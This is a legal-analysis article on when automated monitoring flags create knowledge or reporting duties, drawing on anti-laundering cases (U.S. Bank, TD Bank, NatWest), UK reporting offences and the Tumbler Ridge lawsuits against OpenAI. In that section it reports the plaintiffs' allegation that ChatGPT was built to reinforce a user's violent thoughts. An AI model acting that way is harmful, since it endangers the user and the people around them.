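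The case was about pensions, but Congress used the same phrase in the law on online providers that find child sexual abuse material. The reasoning would help a provider whose staff had left a flag unopened. It would help less if logs recorded that a reviewer had opened the flag and spent ten minutes on it, because the Court accepted that circumstantial evidence can prove actual knowledge.

### Deliberately not looking

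Courts often treat wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. In the leading American case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Hong Kong company Pentalpha copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. SEB had an American patent, and Pentalpha was liable for inducing others to infringe it only if Pentalpha knew that their actions infringed a patent.

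For wilful blindness, the Supreme Court requires that a defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha met both requirements. It knew that SEB's fryer was innovative and sold well in America, but it copied one bought in Hong Kong, which carried no American patent markings, and did not tell its own lawyer about the copying. The Court rejected the appeals court's lower standard, deliberate indifference to a known risk.

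An ordinary backlog of flags probably does not meet the first requirement. If the monitor is wrong 92% of the time, a manager who leaves one flag unread believes there is an 8% chance that it is right, which is not a high probability. The position looks different for a batch of 50 unread flags, if each is right or wrong independently of the others:

chance that at least one is right = 1 − 0.92^50 ≈ 0.98

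The manager can be almost certain that the batch includes a money launderer without believing it of any particular customer. *Global-Tech* does not settle whether that is enough. English law is less helpful to the prosecutor on this point. In *Manifest Shipping v Uni-Polaris* (2001), a marine insurance case, Lord Scott said that a court can treat someone who avoided confirming a suspicion as having knowledge only if the suspicion was targeted on specific facts. Wilful blindness also adds little to the UK duty to report laundering, because anyone who suspects enough to be wilfully blind already has the suspicion that triggers the duty.

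Deliberate action can also be hard to prove. A bank that employs too few analysts may just be saving money. A manager who tells analysts not to open any flag about an executive is acting deliberately, and the instruction is also evidence of the manager's belief, since there is little reason to single out those flags except fear of what they contain. But the prosecutor still has to identify a person who held that belief and persuade the court to attribute it to the bank.

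### The duty to run a programme that works

A regulator can avoid that problem by instead charging the bank with having an inadequate anti-laundering programme. American banks must have a programme that is reasonably designed to detect and report suspicious activity, and a bank without one has broken the law even if nobody there suspected a single customer. An examiner can prove the breach from the monitor's settings, the number of analysts and the size of the backlog, without having to decide whether a flag counts as knowledge or suspicion.

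The size of the penalty can still depend on state of mind. The OCC can fine a bank for breaking its programme rule without showing that the breach was wilful, but criminal charges and FinCEN's larger penalties require wilfulness. Even then, wilfulness depends on what managers knew about the programme, which is usually a good deal because they set its budget. Proving that they knew about a particular customer's crime would be much harder.

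Britain's FCA secured NatWest's conviction in 2021 for failing to monitor a customer properly under the Money Laundering Regulations 2007, an offence that requires no guilty mind. The customer, a gold dealer, had deposited about £365 million, including some £264 million in cash, and staff at one branch received notes in bin bags. NatWest's automated monitoring had also wrongly recorded some cash deposits as cheques, which it treated as less risky. The judge accepted that NatWest was not complicit in the laundering and fined it about £265 million.

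### U.S. Bank's limit on alerts

U.S. Bank is the best-known example of a company that limited its suspicious-activity alerts to fit its staffing. In February 2018 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged its parent, U.S. Bancorp, over the bank's wilful failure to maintain an adequate anti-laundering programme. They said that between 2009 and 2014 the bank had capped the number of alerts from its monitoring systems according to staffing levels, instead of setting thresholds according to risk, and had hidden the practice from the OCC.

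The bank's staff had tested what its alert thresholds missed by sampling transactions that fell just below them and investigating those as if the system had flagged them. According to the prosecutors and FinCEN, the staff had found by November 2011 that between 30% and 80% of the transactions they reviewed led to a suspicious activity report. Very few should have if the thresholds had reflected risk. The bank stopped the tests without lowering the thresholds or hiring enough analysts to handle the extra alerts.

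When the bank later re-examined past transactions without the old limits, it generated about 24,000 additional alerts and filed more than 2,000 reports. That is roughly one report for every eleven alerts, a much lower rate than in the tests, though the two exercises looked at different transactions. Both rates reflect badly on the bank because it had chosen not to look for this activity.

U.S. Bancorp paid $613 million in total:

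| Authority | Amount paid |
|---|---|
| Department of Justice | $453 million |
| OCC | $75 million |
| FinCEN | $70 million |
| Federal Reserve | $15 million |

FinCEN set a penalty of $185 million but counted part of the bank's payment to the Department of Justice towards it. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after two years if the bank kept to the agreement. FinCEN later penalised one of the bank's executives personally.

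A cap on flags can remove unread flags from the records. Suppose the invented bank's monitor produces 2,000 flags a month, and its eight analysts can each review 150. They review 1,200 and leave 800 unread. If the bank raises the threshold until the monitor produces only 1,200 flags, none go unread, but still nobody looks at the other 800 payments. The question of whether an unread flag is knowledge arises only in the first case, but the programme duty covers both.

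U.S. Bank might count as wilfully blind. A 30% to 80% chance is much closer to a high probability than 8% is, and stopping the tests looks like a deliberate way to avoid learning more. But the tests did not identify the customers behind the unsampled transactions. Prosecutors charged the bank with running a bad programme, so they did not have to argue that it knew about those customers.

TD Bank's American business went further and left 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, out of automated monitoring between January 2018 and April 2024, according to the Department of Justice. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. The bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay American authorities about $3 billion.

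TD also admitted conspiring to launder money. Unlike the case about the unmonitored transactions, that part depended on people, including employees who took gift cards from a launderer. FinCEN's April 2026 proposal would reserve major action for "significant or systemic" failures, but a monitoring gap of that size would plainly still qualify.

### When somebody looks and does not report

A second charge against U.S. Bank concerned a customer, Scott Tucker, who ran an illegal payday lending business and hid his ownership behind companies that nominally belonged to Native American tribes. After newspaper reports about him in 2011, a bank investigator examined his accounts and told supervisors that he seemed to be "quite the slippery individual". The bank closed the tribal companies' accounts but filed no report until prosecutors subpoenaed it two years later. The investigator's message was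 good evidence of suspicion, and closing the accounts suggested that others at the bank had taken it seriously.

Under the FFIEC's manual, examiners should not criticise a bank for failing to report after reviewing and dropping a flag if it followed an established decision process, unless the failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. If an analyst honestly accepts a customer's claim to have sold a house, the bank is usually protected, even if the customer was lying.

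In June 2025 OpenAI closed an account and did not tell the authorities, much as U.S. Bank had done with Tucker. OpenAI's legal position was different, because companies in Canada "decide for themselves whether to report" such threats, according to CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa.

### What OpenAI has admitted about Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, according to police, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

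Sixteen days later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. An automated system had detected Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Human reviewers then checked it for violations of OpenAI's usage policy and for a possible referral to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for referral.

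After the police released the shooter's name, OpenAI found that she had used a second account, and told them about it. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria, because a user planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the first account.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the usual process. Software flags an account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

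In a letter that the local newspaper, Tumbler RidgeLines (2026), published in April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the banned account. He acknowledged that OpenAI made no report, which was never in dispute, but did not admit that it had a legal duty to make one. British Columbia's Apology Act also prevents courts there from treating an apology as proof of fault.

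### What the plaintiffs allege

The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's reviewers recognised the danger and that its leaders overruled them. The table separates these allegations from OpenAI's own account. The descriptions of the allegations come from Bond (2026), *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, and from Edelson PC (2026), the plaintiffs' law firm.

| | OpenAI's account | The plaintiffs' allegation |
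|---|---|---|
| Flag | Software detected the account | Software flagged "gun violence activity and planning" |
| Review | People considered a referral | A safety team found a credible threat to real people and urged OpenAI to tell the police |
| Decision | The case did not meet the threshold | Leaders overruled the team |
| Second account | OpenAI learned of it after the shooting | OpenAI failed to act on it |

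Sources outside the lawsuits offer some support for the alleged recommendation. Van Dort (2026), in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. The Next Web (2026) says that some of them recommended contacting Canadian police, and traces the account of the debate to the *Wall Street Journal*. The reports do not independently confirm one another if they all rely on the *Journal*'s sources. O'Leary's letter does not mention any recommendation.

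The allegation about who made the decision is weaker. Complaints filed in September allege that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, or someone under him made it, and that Altman approved it. They allege this "on information and belief", which means that the plaintiffs believe it but do not claim first-hand knowledge. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved, and denied that public relations played any part. Kwon's quoted statement does not address whether the reviewers recommended telling the police.

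That recommendation matters a great deal in deciding what OpenAI knew. If the reviewers believed that the user threatened real people, an American court could attribute what they had learned to OpenAI under the ordinary rule of imputation, even if their superiors disagreed. The superiors' own view might not help OpenAI either, because someone can conclude that a threat is not "credible and imminent" and still think there is a more than fanciful possibility of violence. If a law had required OpenAI to report a suspicion, as UK law requires of banks, the ban and the internal debate would have been strong evidence that it had one. But OpenAI set its own threshold for reporting, well above suspicion.

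In another Edelson PC case, a woman says that her former partner used ChatGPT to harass her, and that OpenAI's system had flagged him for "mass casualty weapons" before a human reviewer restored his account.

### The lawsuits so far

The parents of a 12-year-old girl who survived with a severe brain injury filed the first suit in the British Columbia Supreme Court in March 2026. They alleged that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" that the shooter was using ChatGPT to plan a mass casualty event (The Associated Press, *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting*, 2026).

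Seven suits followed in federal court in San Francisco on 29 April, including one on behalf of the same girl. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI and Altman of negligence, wrongful death, aiding and abetting the shooting, selling a defective product and breaking California's unfair competition law. Thirty more plaintiffs, including students and teachers, sued there on 2 September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation.

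British Columbia itself sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, claiming that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). It wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) says the province's claim that leaders overruled the safety team relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*.

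OpenAI wants the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits heard in Canada. In its motions to dismiss, it argued that the cases involve British Columbia's police, schools, mental health treatment and gun laws, and that the witnesses and records are there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

The only ruling reported by early December came on 3 December, when Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to seal all of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) says that she allowed only narrow redactions, such as instructions for making weapons. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' messages, applies to ChatGPT. She did not decide what OpenAI knew or whether it should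 have called the police.

On 7 December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, saying it had no duty to report. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) quotes OpenAI's argument that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. If the judge agrees, the negligence claim over the missing report could fail no matter how much OpenAI's reviewers knew.

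### If nobody had read the flag

If OpenAI's software had flagged the account in June 2025 and nobody had opened the flag, the claim that ChatGPT was a defective product would hardly change, because it concerns the chatbot's design and its replies to the shooter, not what a reviewer read. NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, according to the plaintiffs, the model was built to reinforce violent thoughts when it should have challenged them.

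Without the reviewers and the leaders they allegedly warned, the aiding and abetting claim would be much harder to prove. California courts require actual knowledge of the specific wrong, as the state's Court of Appeal held in *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a Ponzi scheme case. The plaintiffs would have to argue that a label in an unread queue amounted to that knowledge. The allegation of "specific knowledge" in the British Columbia suit would face the same difficulty.

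Part of the negligence claim might survive even if nobody had reviewed the flag. The psychotherapist's duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court applied it to a therapist who had recognised that a patient was dangerous or "reasonably should have" done so. The words "reasonably should have" cover constructive knowledge. If a court extended the duty to chatbot companies on that standard, the plaintiffs could argue that a careful company would have opened the flag. They would then have to prove that OpenAI's reviewers would have recognised a credible threat and called the police, and that the police would have prevented an attack eight months later. In the case as it stands, OpenAI admits that it reviewed the flag, and the plaintiffs say that the reviewers did recognise the threat.

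California's legislature later narrowed the therapist's duty to warn to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Under that narrower duty, the plaintiffs could not succeed just by showing that OpenAI should have realised the danger. They might reply that the shooter communicated with OpenAI whenever she typed a message to ChatGPT. The judge in *Renault v Fleetpro* similarly accepted that a person can make a false statement to a company's machine. Even so, the plaintiffs would still have to show that she made a threat against an identifiable victim.

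The plaintiffs also could not use the charge that succeeded against U.S. Bank, which was breach of a law requiring an adequate monitoring programme. Edelson PC lists no claim that OpenAI breached such a law, so the plaintiffs need to show that negligence law imposes a similar duty.

OpenAI says that it did not know about the second account until after the shooting. Unless the plaintiffs can disprove that, they cannot rely on a reviewer's knowledge. They can still argue that OpenAI should have found the account, since O'Leary admits that the company's system for detecting banned users who return missed this one.

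OpenAI's latest defence may help the plaintiffs a little. According to Bot Mutiny, the company says ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times. OpenAI offers this as evidence that the product behaved safely, but the plaintiffs could use it to argue that a reasonable company would have had someone look at an account with that many refusals.

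## Who has to report

An AI system never has a duty to report, because reporting laws put their duties on people and companies. An AI monitor can find the evidence, draft the report and even send it, but if no report is filed, a regulator has to hold a person or a company responsible. US law is explicit about this for the anti-money-laundering programme that every bank must have. FinCEN restated in April 2026 that the duty to maintain the programme must be performed by "persons in the United States" whom regulators can supervise. A bank can still use AI agents, because that wording seems aimed at work sent abroad and a bank is itself a legal person, but it cannot argue that its duty has passed to them.

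The duty to report could fall on the bank, the employees who handle flags, or an outside company that runs the monitor. American and British law assign it differently.

### A duty on the bank or on its staff

The US rule on suspicious activity reports, as published in eCFR, begins "Every bank shall file". If an analyst wrongly closes a flag, the bank, not the analyst, has failed to file. The statute, printed in govinfo's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, also lets the Treasury require reports from "any director, officer, employee, or agent" of a financial institution, but the Treasury has not used that power in the rule for banks. Most of the large penalties therefore fall on institutions. In August 2026 FinCEN assessed $125 million against UBS Financial Services for wilful violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, its largest such penalty on a broker-dealer, according to Morrison Foerster.

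The UK puts the duty on individuals. *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, Section 330* (2002) applies to anyone in a regulated business who receives information that makes them suspect laundering, or gives them reasonable grounds to. Such a person commits an offence if two more things are true:

- The person can identify the launderer or locate the laundered property, or should realise that the information may help to do so.
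- The person does not tell a nominated officer or the National Crime Agency (NCA), which has replaced SOCA, as soon as is practicable.

*Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, Section 331* creates a separate offence for a nominated officer who fails to pass the matter on to the NCA. Each offence carries up to five years in prison. In an earlier appeal in Jayesh Shah's case, Lord Justice Lewison of the Court of Appeal said the Act envisages that staff "will report their suspicions internally to the nominated officer", who may or may not then form a suspicion too.

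| | US rule for banks | UK sections 330 and 331 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | The bank | The person who received the information, then the nominated officer |
| Who receives the report | FinCEN | The nominated officer or the NCA, then the NCA |
| Time limit | Usually 30 days | As soon as is practicable |
| Whose knowledge or grounds count | The bank's | The individual's |

An American regulator only has to show that the bank had at least a reason to suspect, and doesn't have to name the employee who should have filed a report. But a British prosecutor using section 330 needs a particular defendant, and there may be very few people to charge if the bank has replaced its analysts with software.

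### When only a machine has "suspected"

Suppose a British bank stops using analysts and has its monitor send flags straight to the nominated officer. Section 331, the offence written specially for nominated officers, applies only if the information came to the officer "in consequence of a disclosure made under section 330". Parliament was thinking of a disclosure by a cashier or analyst with a suspicion. A monitor is not a person who can make that disclosure, so on its wording section 331 seems not to apply.

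Section 330 fills most of the gap, because it covers all bank employees, normally including the nominated officer. But its conditions differ slightly from those of section 331. The officer could hardly comply by reporting to a nominated officer, and would have to report to the NCA. The officer could also use the lack-of-training defence, which section 331 does not offer. Automating the analysts' work would therefore shift the nominated officer from section 331 to an offence meant for ordinary staff.

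| What happens to the flag | Who could commit an offence by not reporting |
|---|---|
| An analyst reads it and reports it to the nominated officer | The officer, under section 331 |
| An analyst reads it and closes it | The analyst, under section 330 |
| The monitor sends it to the officer, who reads it | The officer, probably under section 330 |
| Nobody opens it | Probably nobody |

In the middle two cases, the person who read the flag need not have suspected anything. The official notes to the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* call the reasonable-grounds part of section 330 a "negligence test". The UK Supreme Court read similar words the same way in *R v Lane and Letts* (2018), a case about sending money that might fund terrorism. It held that "reasonable cause to suspect" does not require actual suspicion, only that a reasonable person would suspect given the information available to the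 accused. An analyst who reads that the chief financial officer's supplier has a vacant address and uses the officer's own bank account could therefore commit the offence by not reporting it, even if the analyst suspected nothing.

The negligence test helps a prosecutor much less if nobody has read the flag, because the information must still have come to somebody. A flag in one analyst's inbox has arguably come to that analyst, much as a complaint counts under the American product-safety rules when a capable employee receives it. It is harder to say that a flag in a queue shared by eight analysts has come to any of them. Judges are also usually reluctant to read the wording of a serious criminal offence broadly.

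A prosecutor might instead argue that the compliance manager had to report, because the manager knows that about 160 of the month's 2,000 flagged payments are reportable. The manager cannot name the launderers, but section 330 also covers someone who should realise that their information may help to identify them, and a list of flagged payments plainly may. On this reading, the manager would have to disclose the whole list. A court would have good reason to reject that reading, because a manager who knew only that the monitor works in general would have to report thousands of innocent customers. The manager could also argue that having staff check the flags first was a reasonable excuse.

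A recent change to the Act suggests that the results of a computer search can trigger the duty to report once they reach a person. The UK government can now send a bank an eligibility verification notice, which requires the bank to search its data for accounts that may show a customer is not entitled to welfare benefits. Since February 2026, section 330 has exempted information that a person obtained only by complying with such a notice, even if it made them suspicious. Parliament would have had little need for this exemption if such results could never trigger the duty.

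The law firm Kingsley Napley's *Will the CPS' decision to update its guidance mean an increase* (2021) says that prosecutions for breaching the individual duty under section 330 had been rare. In June 2021, however, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) widened the circumstances in which it might bring them. According to the Law Society's *Prosecution of 'failure to disclose' offences*, Lord Goldsmith, a former attorney general, had told Parliament during debate on the Act that prosecutors would use the measure only where somebody had planned or carried out laundering. Under the new guidance, an analyst who ignores strong grounds for suspicion can be charged even if there is not enough evidence that anyone did either.

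### Managers who control the monitor

In the United States, the duty to file belongs to the bank, but federal law also allows civil penalties against individual officers and employees who wilfully violate the Bank Secrecy Act. In March 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, former chief operational risk officer at U.S. Bank, $450,000. The bank had capped its alerts to suit its staffing.

FinCEN accused LaFontaine of failing to prevent the bank's violations despite repeated warnings, not of ignoring a flag about a particular customer. Two subordinates had told him they thought the caps made the monitoring system inadequate. Staff memos described a rise in suspicious activity reports and law enforcement inquiries that had left the team "stretched dangerously thin". The OCC had warned the bank several times about basing caps on its staffing, and FinCEN had already taken public action against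 other banks for doing so. FinCEN's director, Kenneth Blanco, said LaFontaine's actions "prevented the proper filing of many, many SARs".

Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer* calls the case the first of its kind. FinCEN had earlier pursued a compliance officer outside banking, Thomas Haider, formerly of the money transmitter MoneyGram. He settled in 2017 for $250,000 and accepted a temporary ban from compliance work. LaFontaine received no ban. His case also ended in a consent order, so no court tested FinCEN's view of what he should have done.

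Managers who oversee an AI monitor are likely to receive the same kind of evidence as the evidence against LaFontaine. They may never open a flag, but they see test results, staffing requests and backlog figures.

An analyst who wrongly dismisses a single valid flag faces less legal risk in America than in Britain, where section 330 applies to whoever received the information. A British manager who ignores a weak system may still face action from the regulator. In 2016 the FCA fined Steven Smith, the money laundering reporting officer at Sonali Bank's UK business, £17,900 over failings in its anti-money-laundering systems and barred him from similar roles.

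### When an outside company runs the monitor

Many banks buy their monitoring from a vendor. If the vendor is the bank's agent, an American court can impute what the vendor's employees know to the bank. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a vendor is the bank's agent if it has agreed to act on the bank's behalf and under the bank's control, whatever the contract calls it.

A vendor that only licenses software to the bank is usually not the bank's agent in reviewing flags, because its staff do not review any. An engineer who sees the flag on the chief financial officer while fixing a fault has learned something outside the job. If the vendor's staff also review flags for the bank, follow its procedures and take its instructions on difficult cases, they look much more like agents, and what they learn about a customer is what the bank hired them to find out. If one of them reads about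 the vacant address, the bank may count as knowing about it before any of its own employees do.

The Restatement makes an exception for facts that an agent has a duty to someone else not to disclose, which matters for a vendor with several clients. Suppose the vendor's analyst learns from one bank's confidential records that the supplier is a sham, and a second client bank also pays that supplier. The second bank would not count as knowing this, because the analyst must keep the first bank's secrets. But if the vendor trained one model on both banks' cases, the model might give the supplier a high score at the second bank without anyone disclosing a fact. The second bank would then have a flag without any accompanying human knowledge.

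In the English courts, Shah's case raised a question similar to whether a vendor's suspicion counts as the bank's. HSBC argued that it could refuse a payment if "it or its agent" suspected money laundering. Shah's barrister replied that the suspicion should come from the bank itself, not from another company the customer had never chosen to deal with. Mr Justice Supperstone accepted the suspicion of Michael Wigley, who worked for a different HSBC company. The ruling gives only limited support to a bank that outsources its reviews, because Wigley belonged to the same group and was doing the nominated officer's job.

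Whether a vendor is an agent or an independent contractor can change a reporting deadline by weeks. Under HIPAA, a hospital must notify patients of a breach without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering it. Suppose a vendor's employee discovers a breach on 1 March 2026 and tells the hospital on 20 March.

| The vendor's status | When the hospital discovers the breach | Latest date to notify patients |
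|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1 March | 30 April |
| Independent contractor | 20 March | 19 May |

The second row assumes that the hospital could not reasonably have discovered the breach sooner. In its 2013 commentary on the rules, the US health department said the main factor is whether the hospital has the right to control how the vendor does the work, for example by giving instructions along the way.

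HIPAA also requires a vendor handling health data to tell the hospital about the breach. The GDPR similarly requires a processor, a company that handles personal data on another's behalf, to notify the controller without undue delay. The European Data Protection Board generally treats the controller as aware of the breach once the processor has told it, so it does not rely on the American idea of imputing an agent's knowledge.

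A bank's vendors usually have no duty to report under the US rule, which requires only the bank to file. The statute still forbids the bank's contractors, staff and agents from telling the people involved that they have been reported.

A vendor's position in Britain is less certain. Section 330 covers information that came to a person in the course of "a business in the regulated sector", and does not say the business must be that person's employer. A prosecutor could argue that a vendor's analyst received the flag in the course of the bank's business. If that argument succeeded, telling the bank's nominated officer might not be enough, because the section defines a nominated officer as someone appointed by the employer of the person accused of failing to report. Unless the vendor has appointed its own officer, the analyst's safest course would be to report to the NCA.

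### When the suspect receives the flag

Suppose the bank sends all flags about suppliers to the finance department, and the chief financial officer opens the one about the sham supplier and closes it. The officer knows the flag is right. Whether that knowledge counts as the bank's depends partly on the adverse-interest rule, the exception to imputation for agents who act against the company.

Imputation normally rests on the expectation that agents will pass on what they learn. An exception applies to an employee who is stealing from the company, because no one would expect the employee to report the theft. The Restatement limits this exception to agents who intend to act solely for their own purposes or somebody else's, so it does not cover an officer who was also trying to help the bank. New York's highest court took an especially strict view in *Kirschner v. KPMG* (2010), requiring the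 agent to have "totally abandoned" the company's interests.

A court may impute the officer's knowledge to the bank even when the officer acted purely for personal gain. The bank cannot knowingly keep the profits of the fraud while denying that it knew what the officer knew. An outsider who dealt with the bank in good faith may also be able to rely on that knowledge. Many American courts make a further exception for a "sole actor", such as a person who owns and runs a company alone, because that person has nobody else in the company to hide anything from. A chief financial officer who answers to a board is not normally a sole actor.

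The adverse-interest rule keeps the officer's knowledge from being attributed to the bank, but the flag is still in the bank's systems. A US regulator could still argue that the vacant address and the matching account number gave the bank reason to suspect. The bank would reply that the only person who read the flag had every reason to hide it. That reply would not be very persuasive, because the bank chose to send flags about the finance department to the head of that department.

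Section 330 does not cover the officer's silence about their own crime, and nobody else has received the information, because the flag went only to the officer it was about. As a result, it may be that nobody committed the offence of failing to disclose.

If somebody else at the bank finds the flag and the bank reports the officer, federal law forbids the bank from telling the officer. Under the OCC's rule for national banks, management must normally notify the board or a board committee promptly after filing a report. When the report concerns one of the bank's own directors or executive officers, management must keep it from that person but tell every other director who is not under suspicion. If the crime is ongoing, the bank must also telephone law enforcement and the OCC, according to the rule's text on Casemine.

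Software makes it easy to break this secrecy by accident. A case-management system might email the head of finance whenever the status of a finance case changes, and the suspect would then learn of the report from a "report filed" message. The ban covers the report and anything that would reveal its existence, but not the underlying facts. Showing the suspect the original flag therefore might not break the confidentiality rule, although it could easily ruin the investigation.

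Under section 330, British employees can disclose to either the nominated officer or the NCA, so an analyst who suspects the nominated officer can go straight to the agency.

### Protection for a report that no person checked

An innocent customer may sue a bank that reports them. In the United States, a safe harbour gives banks immunity for disclosing "any possible violation of law or regulation". Under this wording, a bank that sends a report based on a flag that nobody has read has a good claim to protection, because the bank has made the disclosure and the statute does not mention anyone's suspicion.

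Courts have disagreed about whether the safe harbour requires good faith. In *Lee v. Bankers Trust* (1999), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that it does not. In *Lopez v. First Union* (1997), the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, had required a good-faith suspicion that somebody may have broken the law. A bank there might have to show who held the suspicion, which is close to what HSBC had to prove in London. In the same ruling, the Eleventh Circuit let a customer's claim continue against another bank, which had allegedly given federal agents access to about 1,100 accounts after noticing unusual movements of money. A bank that reported all 2,000 of its monitor's flags without reading them would be in a rather similar position.

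Congress has since given banks a better argument that the safe harbour covers automated reports. In the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, it told the Treasury to establish "streamlined, including automated, processes" for filing simple reports, and to consider structuring when setting the standards. The safe harbour covers disclosures made under the same part of the statute, and it would be odd for Congress to arrange for automated reports but leave the banks that file them open to lawsuits. The argument is strongest for simple reports that follow the Treasury's conditions. It is weaker for an AI agent's unreviewed theory that an executive controls a sham supplier, because that is not a simple case.

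The safe harbour doesn't protect the bank from the government, so FinCEN could still penalise a bank whose automated reports were late or useless. The secrecy rule names contractors, but the safe harbour names only directors, officers, employees and agents. A vendor that is not the bank's agent must therefore keep the report secret but may not be protected if the customer sues it.

In Britain, legal protection for people who report depends more heavily on suspicion. Section 337 of the Proceeds of Crime Act protects them from claims that they broke a duty of confidence by reporting, but only if the information made them know or suspect, or gave them reasonable grounds to know or suspect, that someone was laundering money. An analyst who has read a detailed flag could meet that test without being suspicious. It is much less clear that a bank could meet it by automatically forwarding a score.

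Since 2015, section 338 has also excluded civil liability for an "authorised disclosure" made in good faith. A disclosure is authorised if it reports that property is criminal property, usually before the bank moves the money. The definition of criminal property depends on what the bank knows or suspects. If the monitor flagged a payment but the bank itself suspected nothing, there may be no criminal property to disclose, and the protection may not apply. A court might read the section broadly to avoid that result, since Parliament wanted to encourage reports. It would still have to decide whether a bank acts in good faith when it forwards flags knowing that 92% of them are wrong.

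Even if the protection applies, it covers liability "in respect of the disclosure", which does not obviously include liability for delaying the customer's payments. A bank that asks the NCA for consent to make a payment may have to wait seven working days for an answer, and another 31 days if the agency refuses. HSBC defended such delays by proving that a person had suspected Shah. A bank that froze payments because of flags that nobody had read could not prove that.

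## Setting rules for handling flags, with a worked case

A bank should settle its procedure before the monitor raises its first flag, because it can't create a suspicion, or good evidence of one, after it has frozen a payment. The steps below are for the invented bank, but a hospital or manufacturer would face most of the same choices.

### Who receives a flag

The bank should name one person to receive flags and assign each one to a named analyst. A shared queue is the easiest to run, because work continues when somebody is ill, but it leaves unclear who has received each flag. A committee is better suited to making difficult decisions than to receiving flags. FFIEC accepts a committee as the final decision maker if the bank has a clear process for settling disagreements.

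The company should appoint its nominated officer in writing. HSBC's failure to document Michael Wigley's appointment gave Jayesh Shah's barrister another argument against the bank. CMS's *Banks' obligations to customers are subject to money laundering reporting requirements* advises banks to appoint the officer formally for every relevant company in the group.

The named person also needs a substitute, in case a flag implicates them or their boss. The software should automatically bypass anyone who approved, requested or received the payment, along with the people who report to them. The bank can't rely on someone noticing the conflict, because the first person to notice may be the suspect. The software should match account numbers as well as names, since a suspect's name may not appear on the invoice.

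FFIEC quotes older guidance that, if a report concerns an insider, a bank should depart from its usual notification policy, document the departure and tell senior staff who are not involved. A bank that writes this exception into its procedure won't have to improvise it later.

### What the policy should call a flag

Treating every flag as a suspicion would produce 1,840 needless reports a month. Managers would have a reason to leave flags unread if company policy treated a flag as meaningless until somebody read it, and a court would not have to follow that policy.

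It is better to treat a flag as information that somebody must review by a deadline. JMLSG's *Monitoring customer activity* (2021), consultation guidance from a British financial industry body, takes a similar view. It describes monitoring systems as detecting unusual behaviour, which may lead to suspicion after analysis. The invented bank might adopt this wording:

> A flag is a request for a review, and staff must not describe it as a finding that anyone has done wrong. The facts in a flag may give the bank reason to suspect someone, so a named reviewer must read it within five working days, or one working day if it concerns an employee.

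The policy should also state whether an AI agent's written conclusion counts as the bank's decision, because the filing deadline may depend on the answer.

### Thresholds and staffing

Suppose the bank has 20 reviewers, each with 130 hours a month for flags, and a proper review takes two hours. The month's 2,000 flags need 4,000 hours, but the team has only 2,600, enough for 1,300 reviews, so 700 flags stay unread. If reviewers take flags in random order, about 56 of those 700 would be correct, given the monitor's precision of 8%. At this rate, the backlog would reach 4,200 flags after six months, more than three months' work for the whole team.

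The table compares several ways to respond. It assumes that a full review always identifies a reportable payment and that the 700 lowest-scoring flags have a precision of 4%.

| Response | Flags read | Reportable payments found | Reportable, flag unread | Reportable, never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1,300 | 104 | 56 | 40 |
| Higher threshold | 1,300 | 132 | 0 | 68 |
| Highest scores first | 1,300 | 132 | 28 | 40 |
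| 11 more reviewers | 2,000 | 160 | 0 | 40 |
| Quick check first | 2,000 | 157 | 0 | 40 |

Raising the threshold until the monitor produces 1,300 flags catches as much crime as reading the highest scores first, because the team reads the same flags either way. But ranking keeps the other 700 on record and lets reviewers work further down the list in a quiet month. FinCEN's April 2026 proposal gives ranking some support, because it would require banks to direct more attention to higher-risk customers and activities.

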